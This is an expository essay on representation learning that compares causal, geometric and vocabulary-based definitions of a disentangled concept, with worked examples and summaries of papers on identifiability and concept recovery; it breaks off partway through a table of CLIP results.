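# Do causal and concept-based accounts of representation learning mean the same thing by a disentangled concept?

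## What a learned concept is, and what it means to disentangle one

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a neural network turns raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a list of numbers suited to some task. This list is the network's representation of the input. Researchers often want to know whether one part of the list, perhaps a single number, stands for only one property of the thing in the photograph, such as its colour. They call such a property a concept, and they call a representation disentangled when it keeps its concepts in separate parts. Neither term has a settled meaning. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* that the field had no commonly accepted definition of disentanglement, and later authors have added more definitions.

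Concept-based explanations are meant to resolve an ambiguity in older explanations of what networks do. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, illustrate it with a photograph of a red sports car that a network has tagged as "positive". A saliency map, a common kind of explanation, highlights the pixels that contributed most to the tag. Here it highlights the car, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to a car, to something red or to something sporty. A network that relies on "car" will also tag a grey hatchback, and one that relies on "red" will tag a red postbox, yet their maps of the original photograph could look the same. A concept-based explanation should settle this by naming the property the network relied on, but it can do so only if the number labelled "red" tracks redness alone. If that number also changes with the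 object's shape, "positive because red" may be false, and nobody could tell from reading the explanation.

### How factors become an image

Many authors define what a representation should separate by starting with how the data were produced. Generative factors are variables in the world that help produce an observation, such as the shape G₁ and colour G₂ of a simple object in a picture. A mixing function f turns their values into the observed data, X = f(G₁, G₂). For a computer-generated picture, f is the renderer. For a photograph, f includes the effects of the lighting, optics and camera, and nobody can write it down. The learner receives only the images, so the factors are latent (unobserved). An encoder, usually a neural network, maps an image X to a representation M (many papers write Z).

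The encoder can recover only information that the image contains. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) therefore makes the standard assumption that f is injective, meaning that two different settings of the latent variables never give the same image. If a box completely hides a ball, that assumption fails, and no encoder can recover the ball's colour from the image.

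*Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) distinguishes the generative process, which is in the world, from the generative model, which a computer learns. The model may reproduce every training image and still have internal variables that match nothing in the process.

The causal part of the story needs one more tool. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, giving its value as a function of its direct causes and some random noise. Suter and colleagues mention objects that come off 3D printers, where certain shapes may be available only in some colours. Let C be the printer:

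$$C \leftarrow N_C, \qquad G_1 \leftarrow f_1(C, N_1), \qquad G_2 \leftarrow f_2(C, N_2), \qquad X \leftarrow f(G_1, G_2)$$

Each left-pointing arrow means "takes its value from", and the N terms are independent noise. The model's graph has arrows from the printer to shape and to colour, and from both to the image, but none between shape and colour. The encoder adds an arrow from X to M.

A made-up example shows what the missing arrow means. Two printers each make half of the objects. Printer A makes cubes 90 per cent of the time and uses red 90 per cent of the time; for printer B, both figures are 10 per cent. Within each printer, shape and colour are independent. Half of all the objects are cubes, but among the red objects 82 per cent are cubes (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), because a red object probably came from printer A. Now suppose somebody sprays every object red as it leaves its printer.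 The share of cubes stays at 50 per cent. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this framework, writes this intervention as do(G₂ = red), which means replacing the equation for colour with "red" and leaving the other equations alone. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with the example of open umbrellas, which are good evidence of rain even though closing them does not stop it.

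Shape and colour can be correlated even though changing either one leaves the other unchanged. Suter and colleagues call a process with such factors disentangled. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) gives the example of an animal's features, which are correlated because of its genes although none of them acts on another. In this sense, "disentangled" describes the world. Applied to a network, it means roughly that each coordinate of the representation carries information about at most one factor. An encoder can therefore mix shape and colour in the same coordinate even when they are disentangled in the world.

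### When different models fit the same data

It is hard to tell from the data alone whether an encoder has blended its factors. For example, we can compare three encoders on a picture of an object with size 3 and redness 5, on some scale.

| Encoder | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Output for this picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | size | redness | (3, 5) |
| Relabelled | twice the redness | size | (10, 3) |
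| Blended | size plus redness | size minus redness | (8, −2) |

Each of these pairs determines size and redness exactly, so a decoder, the network that turns a representation back into an image, can rebuild the picture equally well from any of them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the general argument for autoencoders, which consist of an encoder and a decoder trained together to compress an input and restore it. If r is the encoder, q is the decoder and a is any invertible map, then replacing r with a⁻¹∘r and q with q∘a leaves the output unchanged, because q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x)). The training error is therefore the same and gives no reason to prefer either version.

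The relabelled encoder does no harm. Once someone works out which coordinate is which and on what scale, "redness" means what it meant before. The blended encoder has no coordinate that could be called "redness". Making the object one unit redder changes both coordinates, to 9 and −3. If only the first coordinate is raised by one, the decoder draws an object that is half a unit larger and half a unit redder.

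Identifiability rules out such blends. A quantity is identifiable if all the models that fit the data agree on it, apart from stated harmless changes, which for coordinates are usually reordering and rescaling. Joshi and colleagues use the example of speech and music in a recording. One solution may give each its own coordinate while an equally good solution spreads both over several, so what a coordinate labelled "speech" represents depends on which solution training happens to find. The label has a fixed meaning only if every solution that fits keeps the two apart. Nobody can establish identifiability by inspecting one trained network, because it depends on the data, the assumptions and the whole family of models under consideration. Requiring the coordinates to be statistically independent does not in general guarantee identifiability, though more varied data or stronger assumptions about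 the process may.

Which changes count as harmless is partly a choice. Rajendran and colleagues allow reordering, rescaling and a shift of the zero point. Marconato and colleagues allow any stretching of a coordinate that preserves or reverses the order of its values, arguing that a person could still recognise what the coordinate tracks. The choice also depends on the purpose. Redness is half the difference between the blended encoder's two coordinates, so a simple linear classifier could easily separate red objects from the rest. Joshi and colleagues suggest that linear mixing is acceptable for yes-or-no classification, but that editing single items of a model's knowledge requires unmixed coordinates.

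### Three places where a concept may live

Even if an encoder keeps redness in one coordinate, it is still unclear what the concept "red" is. It could be the colour variable in the process that made the data, the one changed by the spray can. It could be a category in the mind of somebody looking at the picture. Or it could be a quantity inside the network that its later steps depend on.

Marconato and colleagues add a human observer to the causal graph. One arrow runs from the image X to the machine's representation M, and another runs from X to the observer's concepts H. H need not match G, the factors that generated the image. For example, a colour-blind observer may be unable to tell apart wavelengths that helped to cause the image, and so lack a concept for one of those factors. Their other example is a picture of a ripe apple. The biological processes that made the apple look ripe are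 causes of the picture, but they mean nothing to most people. "Redness" means something to nearly everyone, but on their account it is a feature that observers pick out because evolution and culture have made it useful to them, not a cause of the apple's appearance.

Whether a property is a generative factor or only an observer's description depends on how one models the process that generates the data. Redness was a factor in the printer example because somebody could set it with a spray can. For most real data, nobody knows the right model. Human vocabularies also change. Rajendran and colleagues point out that the concept of a mobile phone did not exist a hundred years ago.

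A representation can also contain information that the network never uses. Researchers often look for a concept with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal activity. Joshi and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that the property can be decoded, but not whether the network's output depends on it. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models, they judged that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. That figure depends on how the annotators ranked ordinary verbs such as "encodes", so, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, it measures loose wording more than wrong results. Such wording can still lead readers to mistake a concept that can be decoded from the representation for one that the network uses.

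The labels "causal" and "concept-based" do not sort these places out, since each covers two definitions.

| Account | Where its holders look | What makes something one concept |
|---|---|---|
| Causal representation learning | The process that produced the data | It is a variable in that process on which one could intervene |
| Geometric | The space in which the representation lies | It is a direction, and the position along it gives the concept's value |
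| Human vocabulary | The mind of an observer | It has a name that carries over, meaning intact, to part of the representation |
| Causal abstraction | The model's computation | Changing it inside the model has the effects that a simpler causal model predicts |

Causal representation learning is most directly linked to the printer graph. Schölkopf and colleagues describe its task as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations. Causal abstraction also involves interventions, but it relates a detailed model to a simple one and requires matching interventions to have matching effects in both. When the detailed model is a neural network, researchers can test this with interchange interventions, which replace part of the network's activity on one input with its activity on another. A network might pass such a test and still be opaque. Marconato and colleagues observe that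 existing work on causal abstraction does not require the mapping between the two models to be understandable to a person.

The two concept-based definitions differ at least as much. For Rajendran and colleagues, the simplest kind of concept is a vector a in the latent space, and an image has the concept to degree b when ⟨a, Z⟩ = b. They explicitly decline to treat Z as the true mechanism behind the data. The vocabulary-based definition starts from a particular reader. Its best-known application is the concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts and then derives its final answer from them.

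Researchers who know both traditions describe the starting point of causal representation learning differently. Joshi and colleagues write that the field generally assumes the data come from human-interpretable variables on which people can imagine intervening. Rajendran and colleagues think this conflates the true factors with human concepts, since there may be far too many true factors to learn and there is no obvious reason why any of them should make sense to people. If the true factors happen to be things people have names for, such as shape and colour on a plain background, they match the concepts an observer would list, and much of the dispute no longer matters. With medical scans and ordinary text, there is no guarantee that they match. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that for a trained language model there are no true concept labels to check against.

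Another reason the printed objects are an easy case is that their shape and colour do not affect each other. The temperature of a piece of metal does affect its colour, and people who understand both words know this. The question is whether a part of a representation that counts as a single concept under one of the four definitions must also count as one under the others. If it only sometimes does, we also need to know what must be true of the data, the network or the reader for the definitions to agree.

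## The causal account: factors that can be changed one at a time

Causal representation learning defines concepts by the process that produced the data. On this account, size and redness are two concepts because something could change an object's size without changing its redness, and vice versa. Researchers adopted this definition partly because an older one, based on statistics alone, had failed.

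Under the older definition, a representation is disentangled if its coordinates are statistically independent, so that knowing one doesn't help in guessing the others. Most methods that aim for this are versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder produces a mean and a spread for each coordinate instead of a single number, and the decoder has to rebuild the picture from a random draw from those distributions. Training also penalises the encoder when the distributions differ from a fixed target, the prior, in which the coordinates are usually independent Gaussians (bell curves) with variance 1. β-VAE gives this penalty more weight, while FactorVAE adds a penalty on total correlation, which measures how far the coordinates are from being independent.

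### Independence does not pick out the factors

Suppose that size G₁ and redness G₂ really are independent, and that each follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A scatter plot of the objects is then a round cloud, which looks the same from every angle. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

$$A = \frac{G_1 + G_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad B = \frac{G_2 - G_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A and B each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence. So A and B meet the older criterion exactly as well as size and redness do, although each mixes the two. The decoder can rotate the axes back before it draws the picture, so the reconstructions are just as good.

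*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the same problem arises for any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, not just Gaussian ones. Infinitely many invertible maps mix the variables so that every new variable depends on every old one, yet leave the joint distribution unchanged. For variables distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, one such map converts each variable to a Gaussian, rotates the result and converts it back. A model that uses the mixed variables produces the same distribution of images as the original, so a method that has only the images cannot tell which model is right. Similar results had existed since the 1990s in independent component analysis, the study of how to separate mixed signals.

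The theorem concerns arbitrary processes, so a method could still succeed in practice if its inductive biases, the built-in preferences that make it choose one solution over another, suited the data. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven sets of simple images, and scored them with six measures that use the true factors. The choice of method explained on average only 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Label-free quantities such as the reconstruction error did not reliably identify the good runs. Borrowing settings that had worked elsewhere also helped little. When both the dataset and the measure changed, the borrowed settings matched or beat a randomly chosen model in only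 54.9 per cent of trials.

### When the factors are correlated

In those experiments the factors varied independently, which real factors rarely do. Foot length and body height are the main example in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020). Tall people tend to have long feet, partly because both depend on age and sex, but we can imagine a person's feet growing while their height stays the same.

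A small calculation shows how badly the older criterion does here. Let C be a setting on a printer that makes objects both larger and redder, again with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$G_1 \leftarrow \sqrt{0.8}\,C + N_1, \qquad G_2 \leftarrow \sqrt{0.8}\,C + N_2$$

The noise terms are independent Gaussians with variance 0.2. Size and redness then each have variance 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For their sum and difference,

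$$\operatorname{Var}(G_1 + G_2) = 1 + 1 + 1.6 = 3.6, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(G_1 - G_2) = 1 + 1 - 1.6 = 0.4$$

and the covariance between the two is 1 − 1 = 0. The sum and the difference are exactly what the blended encoder of the previous section computes, and they are independent. The plain encoder, which reports size and redness, has correlated coordinates. With uncorrelated factors the criterion could not choose between the two encoders; now it chooses the wrong one.

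Träuble and colleagues prove a general version. A model whose prior makes its coordinates independent can perfectly match data generated by dependent factors only if its representation is entangled, assuming a smooth invertible map between the factors and the coordinates. A VAE with one coordinate for size and one for redness would generate large pale objects as often as large red ones, but large pale objects hardly occur in the data, so maximising the fit works against disentanglement.

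They then trained 4,260 models, many of them on image sets in which they had made two factors correlate. In one set, the factors were object size and viewing angle. Of the 180 models trained on the strongest correlation between these two factors, the one that scored best on a common measure of disentanglement still mixed them in two coordinates. One coordinate followed the line along which size and angle rose together, and the other followed the smaller variation across that line. These coordinates are much like the sum and the difference in the calculation.

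In the printer example, the sum alone carries 90 per cent of the total variance, so it is an excellent coordinate for compressing more pictures from the same printers.Träuble and colleagues point to uses beyond the original data, where coordinates that mix factors cause problems. A model trained on people of one sex and age group may later meet people of another, whose foot length and height are related differently. A user may want to generate a person with longer feet and the same height. A decision that should ignore a protected attribute, such as sex, is hard to base on coordinates that mix it with other factors. All these uses involve a change in one factor that was absent or rare in the training data.

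### The definition in terms of interventions

Suter and colleagues based their notion of a disentangled process on such changes, and Marconato and colleagues restate it as an exact condition. A set of factors G is disentangled if, for every factor Gᵢ, every set I of other factors and every choice of values for them,

$$p\big(G_i \mid C,\ do(G_I \leftarrow g'_I)\big) = p(G_i \mid C)$$

Once the common causes C are known, forcing any of the other factors to any values does not change the probabilities for Gᵢ.

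Size and redness meet the causal criterion, although they are correlated. Stretching objects to size 2 after printing leaves their average redness at 0, because the equation for redness does not contain size.

However, the condition applies to a causal model, and a table of sizes and colours does not determine which model is right. A rival model could treat the sum and the difference as the basic variables, each with its own independent noise, and define size and redness as half their total and half their gap. It would fit the same observations and meet the same condition. The spray can counts against this model because spraying an object makes it redder without changing its size, which the model can represent only as a coordinated change to both basic variables. The causal account therefore depends on facts about what can change separately in the world, and somebody has to supply those facts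 or find evidence of them.

For a learned representation M, the test is whether each coordinate is insulated from all factors but one. Suter and colleagues measure failures of insulation with the post-interventional disagreement, or PIDA. In the notation of Marconato and colleagues, where G₋ᵢ stands for all the factors except Gᵢ, it is

$$\mathrm{PIDA}(G_i, M_j \mid g_i, g_{-i}) = d\Big(p\big(M_j \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g_i)\big),\ p\big(M_j \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g_i,\, G_{-i} \leftarrow g_{-i})\big)\Big)$$

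Fix factor Gᵢ at a value, and look at how coordinate Mⱼ is distributed. Then keep Gᵢ fixed, force the other factors to values of your choice as well, and look again. PIDA is the distance d between the two distributions. A second formula takes the worst case over the other factors and averages it over the values of Gᵢ:

$$\mathrm{EMPIDA}(G_i, M_j) = \mathbb{E}_{g_i}\Big[\max_{g_{-i}} \mathrm{PIDA}(G_i, M_j \mid g_i, g_{-i})\Big]$$

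The representation is disentangled if, for every coordinate j, the smallest EMPIDA over factors i is zero. This means that each coordinate has some factor that, once fixed, prevents changes in the other factors from affecting that coordinate.

To apply this to the two encoders, suppose an experimenter can set size and redness anywhere from −3 to 3, and let d be the distance between means. With size fixed at 1, the plain encoder's first coordinate stays at 1 whatever the redness, so the disagreement is zero. The same is true for redness and the second coordinate. The plain encoder therefore passes despite the correlation of 0.8.

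The blended encoder's first coordinate is size plus redness. When size is fixed at 1 and redness varies, the coordinate averages 1. If the experimenter also sets redness to 3, the coordinate becomes 4, a disagreement of 3. The largest disagreement is also 3 at every other size, and it is the same when redness is fixed and size varies. The coordinate's smallest EMPIDA is therefore 3, so the encoder fails. Suter and colleagues turn EMPIDA into a score by dividing it by the coordinate's largest departure from its mean when all factors may change, here 6, and subtracting the result from 1. The blended coordinate scores 0.5 and the plain one scores 1.

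The choice of d matters too. Suter and colleagues compare only means, so an encoder would get a perfect score even if its size coordinate became noisier for redder objects, as long as the coordinate's mean stayed the same. Marconato and colleagues allow any measure of difference between distributions, and the noisy coordinate would fail under a measure sensitive to the change in noise.

Neither version requires the representation to be informative. An encoder that outputs 7 for every picture satisfies the definition, because no intervention changes its output. So does an encoder that represents size in both coordinates and discards redness. Suter and colleagues found a milder case among the five models they compared, where the model with the highest robustness score also preserved the least information about the factors. A zero on EMPIDA means that a coordinate isn't mixed, but a separate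 check has to establish that the representation contains the factors.

### Why separate mechanisms might be worth having

Schölkopf and colleagues make the most ambitious case for the causal account. They start from the principle of independent causal mechanisms. According to this principle, the process that generates a set of variables consists of modules, each of which is the rule by which one variable depends on its direct causes. Changing one module doesn't change the others, and learning how one works provides no information about the others.

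Their example is a set of weather stations for which we know the altitude A and the average yearly temperature T. Altitude affects temperature, so the causal way to write the joint distribution is

$$P(A, T) = P(A)\,P(T \mid A)$$

Austria and Switzerland have stations at different altitudes, so the altitude distribution P(A) differs between them. The physics that makes high places cold is nearly the same in both, so the temperature distribution at a given altitude, P(T | A), hardly changes. Factoring the joint distribution as P(T)P(A | T) fits either country's data just as accurately, but both factors then differ between the countries. Schölkopf and colleagues generalise this into the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis: small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few causal modules, whereas in a non-causal factorisation they tend to affect many or all terms at once.

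If the hypothesis is true, a model with the right modules should need little new data to adapt to a new place. A model moved from Austria to Switzerland would have to relearn the altitudes of the stations, but not how altitude affects temperature. The same modules would also help the model reason about the effects of actions, such as closing an umbrella, which associations alone do not reveal.

Statistical independence is then the special case in which each factor's only cause in the model is its own noise. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the general case with a knife and a fork, which usually appear together. Requiring independent coordinates could lead a learner to merge or blend them, but a useful representation of a table should keep them separate. Their notion of disentanglement is also broader than the one in the formulas above, which would not count altitude and temperature as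 disentangled because one affects the other. A later section discusses such factors.

This argument concerns what a correct causal representation would make possible, and there is less evidence that learned representations deliver it. Locatello and colleagues tested one expected benefit, more efficient learning, by comparing how accurately a classifier recovered the factors after 100 labelled examples and after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with more efficient learning. They warn against reading much into this, since few of their models were well disentangled. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether causal representations have the expected benefits, but it does remove a reason for assuming that learned representations already have them.

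### When nobody can intervene

Every formula in the definition contains a do-operator, which denotes an intervention. Researchers working from a collection of photographs or hospital scans cannot change one factor while holding the others fixed, and they often lack a complete list of the factors. The definition could still be correct for a process that no one can intervene on, but it would be useless as a test of a trained model without some substitute for the interventions.

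Labels are one substitute. Suter and colleagues show that in a disentangled process the effect of setting a factor can be calculated from passive observations, as long as someone has recorded all the other factors:

$$p(x \mid do(G_j \leftarrow g_j)) = \int p(x \mid g_j, g_{-j})\, p(g_{-j})\, dg_{-j}$$

The two printers from the previous section illustrate the calculation. Half of all objects were cubes, but 82 per cent of the red ones were. Suppose a coordinate is 1 for cubes and 0 for other objects. To estimate its average if every object were sprayed red, we weight its values for red cubes (1) and red non-cubes (0) by the shares of cubes and non-cubes among all objects, rather than among the red ones. The result is 0.5, the same as actually spraying every object would give. The method needs examples of every relevant combination, and a factor missing from the records can make the estimate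 wrong.

Simulators remove both difficulties. The benchmark dSprites, a set of computer-drawn flat shapes, contains every combination of shape, scale, orientation and position exactly once. These factors are therefore uncorrelated, so selecting the images with a given scale is equivalent to setting the scale. The score is then easy to calculate for any encoder, but only on drawings whose factors the programmer chose. Träuble and colleagues object to the perfect balance because a method can do well on such data and fail once the factors are correlated.

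In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan propose a check that needs neither labels nor interventions. It considers only which combinations of values occur, not how often. If the factors do not act on one another, and their common cause can make some values rare but never impossible, then every value of one factor can occur with every value of the others. A scatter plot of two factors then fills a rectangle, though some parts may be denser than others. If size and redness each range from −3 to 3, the plot is a square. Their sum and difference fill only a diamond, because a sum of 6 requires both factors to be 3 and the difference to be 0, while a sum of 0 allows any difference from −6 to 6.

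Wang and Jordan's independence-of-support score, IOSS, rescales each coordinate to run from 0 to 1, then measures the largest distance from any point in the resulting box to the nearest value the representation can take. This distance is 0 for the square and about 0.35 for the diamond. They tested whether the score could tell the true factors from mixtures made with random polynomials, using four image sets in which they had raised the correlation between factors above 0.8. It identified the true factors correctly in 89 to almost 100 per cent of cases. Total correlation did so in 86 per cent of cases on one set and in fewer than 17 per cent on the other three, which is to be expected because it penalizes correlation itself.

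The printer example also shows the limits of checking for a filled rectangle. Gaussian variables have no bounds, so in principle size and redness fill the whole plane, and so do their sum and difference. Cutting them off at 3 doesn't help in practice, because an object with size above 1.5 and redness below −1.5 would turn up about once in a million at most, and that corner of the square would be empty in any ordinary sample. The plain encoder would produce a thin streak across its box and the blended encoder a round cloud, so the blended encoder would get the better score. Even with bounded factors and unlimited data, a filled rectangle is necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement. The map from Locatello and colleagues that scrambles evenly spread variables turns a filled square into another filled square. Wang and Jordan prove that, under further conditions, only one representation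 fills a rectangle, up to harmless changes, but those conditions have to exclude maps like this one.

Paired data come closer to a real intervention. Träuble and colleagues tested Ada-GVAE, a method that trains on pairs of pictures in which only some of the factors differ, without labels for which ones. Neighbouring frames in a video of a moving robot arm could provide such pairs. The method compares the encoder's outputs for the two pictures, treats the coordinates that barely differ as shared, and replaces each shared coordinate's two values with their average. If only the colour changes between two pictures, one coordinate of the plain encoder changes but both coordinates of the blended encoder do, so pairs can distinguish the two encoders, which independence could not do. Träuble and colleagues report that this kind of training can undo the blends caused by correlated data, and that a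 small number of labels can do the same for an already trained model. They also note that some pairs cannot be collected, since nobody can photograph the same job applicant with a different sex or race.

Natural changes of environment are the easiest substitute for experiments to obtain, since they happen without an experimenter. If a second factory uses a stronger dye that adds 1 to every object's redness, the plain encoder's average redness coordinate rises by 1 and its average size coordinate stays the same. In the blended encoder, both averages change, with the sum rising by 1 and the difference falling by 1. A learner that assumes sparse shifts would therefore correctly prefer the plain encoder.

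But suppose the second factory differs in the printer setting C instead, which is 1 higher on average. Size and redness both rise by about 0.89. Their sum rises by 1.79, and their difference does not change. If the learner has no variable for the setting, the blended encoder now gives the sparser description, and the same assumption leads to the wrong answer. Schölkopf and colleagues accept that the variables a learner can extract, and how finely it can divide them, depend on the shifts and interventions available to it. Two factories that differ only in their printer settings do not provide the evidence needed to separate size from redness.

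## The concept-based account, first form: directions in a representation

The causal account aims to recover the variables that produced the data. This requires evidence about which variables can change separately. Somebody searching a photo archive for red objects needs only a number that tracks redness, and may not care what else went into the photographs. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) pursue this smaller aim in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*. They try to recover a few chosen concepts instead of the true generative factors, and so need far fewer datasets.

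### Why settle for less than the factors

Rajendran and colleagues worry that there may be too many true factors to learn, partly because of the amount of data required. Methods that recover every latent variable generally need at least as many interventional datasets as there are variables, though a few need fewer because they make stronger assumptions. For ordinary photographs, video or text, that could be more interventions than anyone can run. Some interventions are also impossible, and the paper mentions that experimenters cannot manipulate psychological traits or biological mechanisms.

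They also doubt that a complete list of factors would help a human reader, since people keep inventing concepts and some of these are composites. An estate agent's "kerb appeal", for example, depends on the paint, the garden, the weather and the neighbours' cars, and no single factor corresponds to it.

Finally, they argue that filtered data are easier to get than interventional data, because filtering only requires observing things and sorting them. Hospitals that admit patients with conditions of different severity already hold filtered datasets. So does anyone with captioned photographs, since the pictures captioned "a dog" are a sample filtered for dogs. Keeping only the red objects differs from painting every object red, and the difference matters when one concept causes another. But Rajendran and colleagues show that filtering can be enough to read a concept from a picture.

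### Concepts as directions

Since Z need not be the list of true factors, it can be any list of numbers in which the concepts of interest are linear, as long as the mixing function f is differentiable as well as injective. A concept is linear when its value is a weighted sum of the coordinates. An atomic concept, or atom, is the vector a of these weights, and its value in a picture is

$$\langle a, Z\rangle = a_1 Z_1 + a_2 Z_2 + \dots$$

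The blended encoder from the first section represents an object of size 3 and redness 5 as (8, −2). The atom for redness is a = (½, −½), whose inner product with this vector is 4 + 1 = 5. The atom for size is (½, ½), which gives 4 − 1 = 3. This encoder failed the causal test because each of its coordinates responds to both factors. It contains both concepts under the geometric definition, which lets a concept lie along any direction, not only a coordinate axis.

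All the pictures with redness 5 lie on one flat sheet in the latent space, and those with redness 6 lie on a parallel sheet. A concept may have several dimensions, so in general it is a matrix A whose rows are atoms. A picture satisfies the concept with value b when AZ = b. For example, "small dark red object" has two rows, one for size with a low value and one for redness with a high value.

The atoms in a collection must be linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Size, redness and "size plus redness" could not all be atoms together. This is a much weaker requirement than statistical independence. Size and redness can still have a correlation of 0.8, and one atom can cause another, as altitude affects temperature. Rajendran and colleagues impose no graph on the concepts and assume nothing about the shape of their joint distribution.

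The drawback of this freedom is that the geometry gives no reason to prefer redness to "size plus redness", since every nonzero vector counts as an atom. Redness is the atom to recover only because somebody sorted the data by it. If a shopkeeper instead sorted objects by how much they stand out on a shelf, and this equalled size plus redness, then size plus redness would be the atom to recover.

To make the sorting precise, suppose that a collector wants objects whose redness is b but judges redness with some error. The collector's reading is ⟨a, Z⟩ + ε, where ε is noise, and the collector keeps the objects for which the reading is b. If p is the distribution of all the objects and q is the density of the noise, the objects kept have the distribution

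$$p_C(z) \propto p(z)\, q\big(b - \langle a, z\rangle\big)$$

which Rajendran and colleagues call the concept conditional distribution. For a concept with several atoms, the formula has one q term for each. If the collector wants redness 2 and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, an object of redness 1 has about 14 per cent of the chance of being kept that an object of redness 2 has. So does an object of redness 3. The filter aims at a particular shade, whereas a person asked to pick out the red things would probably keep everything above some level of redness. A filter of that kind doesn't fit the theorem below, which assumes Gaussian noise, although Rajendran and colleagues expect similar results for other kinds of noise, with a modified proof.

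### What the theorem guarantees

The learner receives one unfiltered dataset and m filtered ones. Nobody tells it which atoms each filter used or at what values. Write uᵢ(x) for the true value of atom i in picture x, and ũ for the values in any other model that fits all the datasets exactly. The theorem states that, after renumbering the atoms,

$$\tilde u_i(x) = \lambda_i\big(u_i(x) + w_i\big)$$

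for some nonzero scale λᵢ and shift wᵢ that are the same for every picture. Two people who fit different models will therefore agree about which of two pictures is redder, once they have agreed which end of the scale is red.

The proof compares probabilities before and after filtering, and the case of one atom shows why this works. Let the filters aim at redness b₁ in one dataset and b₂ in another, with noise variance σ². In the log of the ratio between the unfiltered and the filtered density, the unknown distribution p cancels, because the filtered density is just p times the filter. The stretching caused by the mixing function cancels too, because it affects both densities equally at any given picture. What remains is a quadratic in the redness u:

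$$G_e(x) = \ln p(x) - \ln p_e(x) = \frac{(u(x) - b_e)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

A learner can estimate G for each dataset by training a classifier to tell filtered pictures from unfiltered ones. Subtracting one estimate from the other removes the squared term:

$$G_1(x) - G_2(x) = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{\sigma^2}\, u(x) + \text{constant}$$

The left side comes from the data, and the right side is redness on an unknown scale with an unknown zero point. The learner has recovered redness without modelling the mixing function, even if that function is as complicated as a camera.

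With several atoms, each G is a sum of such quadratics, one for each atom in the filter, and the learner has to work out which quadratic belongs to which atom. G is smallest on the set of pictures where all the filtered atoms have their target values. Each filtered atom removes one dimension from this set, so the set's dimension gives the number of atoms in the filter. The same method applied to a sum of several G's gives the number of different atoms used across those datasets, and these counts show which datasets share atoms. The proof then recovers the target values, up to the harmless changes, and uses derivatives to show that any two models that fit must agree on the atoms' values.

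Two conditions ensure that the datasets are varied enough. For any two atoms, some dataset must filter on the first but not the second. If every filter for red objects were also a filter for large ones, nobody could tell the two concepts apart. The second condition generalises the subtraction above. Some weighted combination of the G's must cancel all the squared terms and keep a linear term for every atom. For size and redness, the filtered datasets could be objects of a certain redness, objects of a certain size, and objects filtered on both, at a different redness and a different size. Adding the first two G's and subtracting the third then leaves a weighted sum of size and redness.

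This example uses four datasets for two atoms, including the unfiltered dataset. In general, n atoms require at least n + 2 datasets under these conditions, and n + 2 are typically enough. Adapting an older proof technique would require 2n + 1 datasets. For five concepts, the two numbers are 7 and 11. Neither depends on the dimension of the latent space. Rajendran and colleagues contrast this with causal methods, which would need roughly 1,000 interventional datasets for a latent space with 1,000 dimensions.

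That comparison is fair only if the goal is to recover just the five concepts. The causal methods would recover all 1,000 variables, often with the graph between them. The seven filtered datasets yield a reading for each of the five concepts, but no information about the other 995 dimensions and no prediction of what would happen if someone changed one of the concepts in the world.

### How well it works on data

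To test against known answers, Rajendran and colleagues drew latent variables from random mixtures of three Gaussians, applied a linear or nonlinear mixing function, and filtered the results. They trained a network to tell each filtered dataset from the unfiltered one, restricting its last layer to the quadratic form in the proof. With four atoms, eight latent dimensions and nonlinear mixing, the learned values had an R² of 0.94 with the true ones and a mean correlation coefficient of 0.87, averaged over five runs. R² measures how much of the variation in the true values the learned values explain. The mean correlation coefficient pairs each learned value with one true concept, so mixing concepts together lowers it more than it lowers R².

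The required number of datasets doesn't grow with the latent dimension, but the problem can get harder in practice. With four atoms in 25 dimensions and 5,000 samples per dataset, R² fell to 0.76 and the mean correlation to 0.72. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes exact knowledge of every distribution. The tests may also have fallen slightly outside the theorem's conditions. As described, each filter used only one atom, and with n + 1 such filters, some atoms drop out of the combination that cancels the squares.

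For their test on real models, Rajendran and colleagues used CLIP, a type of model trained to match images with their captions. Captions act somewhat like filters, so CLIP's training resembles the theorem's set-up, but its training objective is different and they don't claim to explain its behaviour. They passed computer-drawn scenes with six known factors through two CLIP models with different architectures. For each factor, they trained classifiers to separate every pair of values, averaged the classifiers' weight vectors to get one direction, and measured where held-back images fell along it. The table gives these readings from one of the two models, for four factors that show the range of results.

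| Factor | Average reading along the learned direction | Correlation between the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Object shape | Four levels: cube 8.2, cylinder 2.9, ball −3.6, ellipsoid −11.8 | 0.95 |
| Object scale | Falls steadily from 10.6 for the smallest to −9.3 for the largest | 0.53 |
| Scene orientation | −4.9 at −30°, 8.2 at 0°, −6.6 at 30° | −0.70 |
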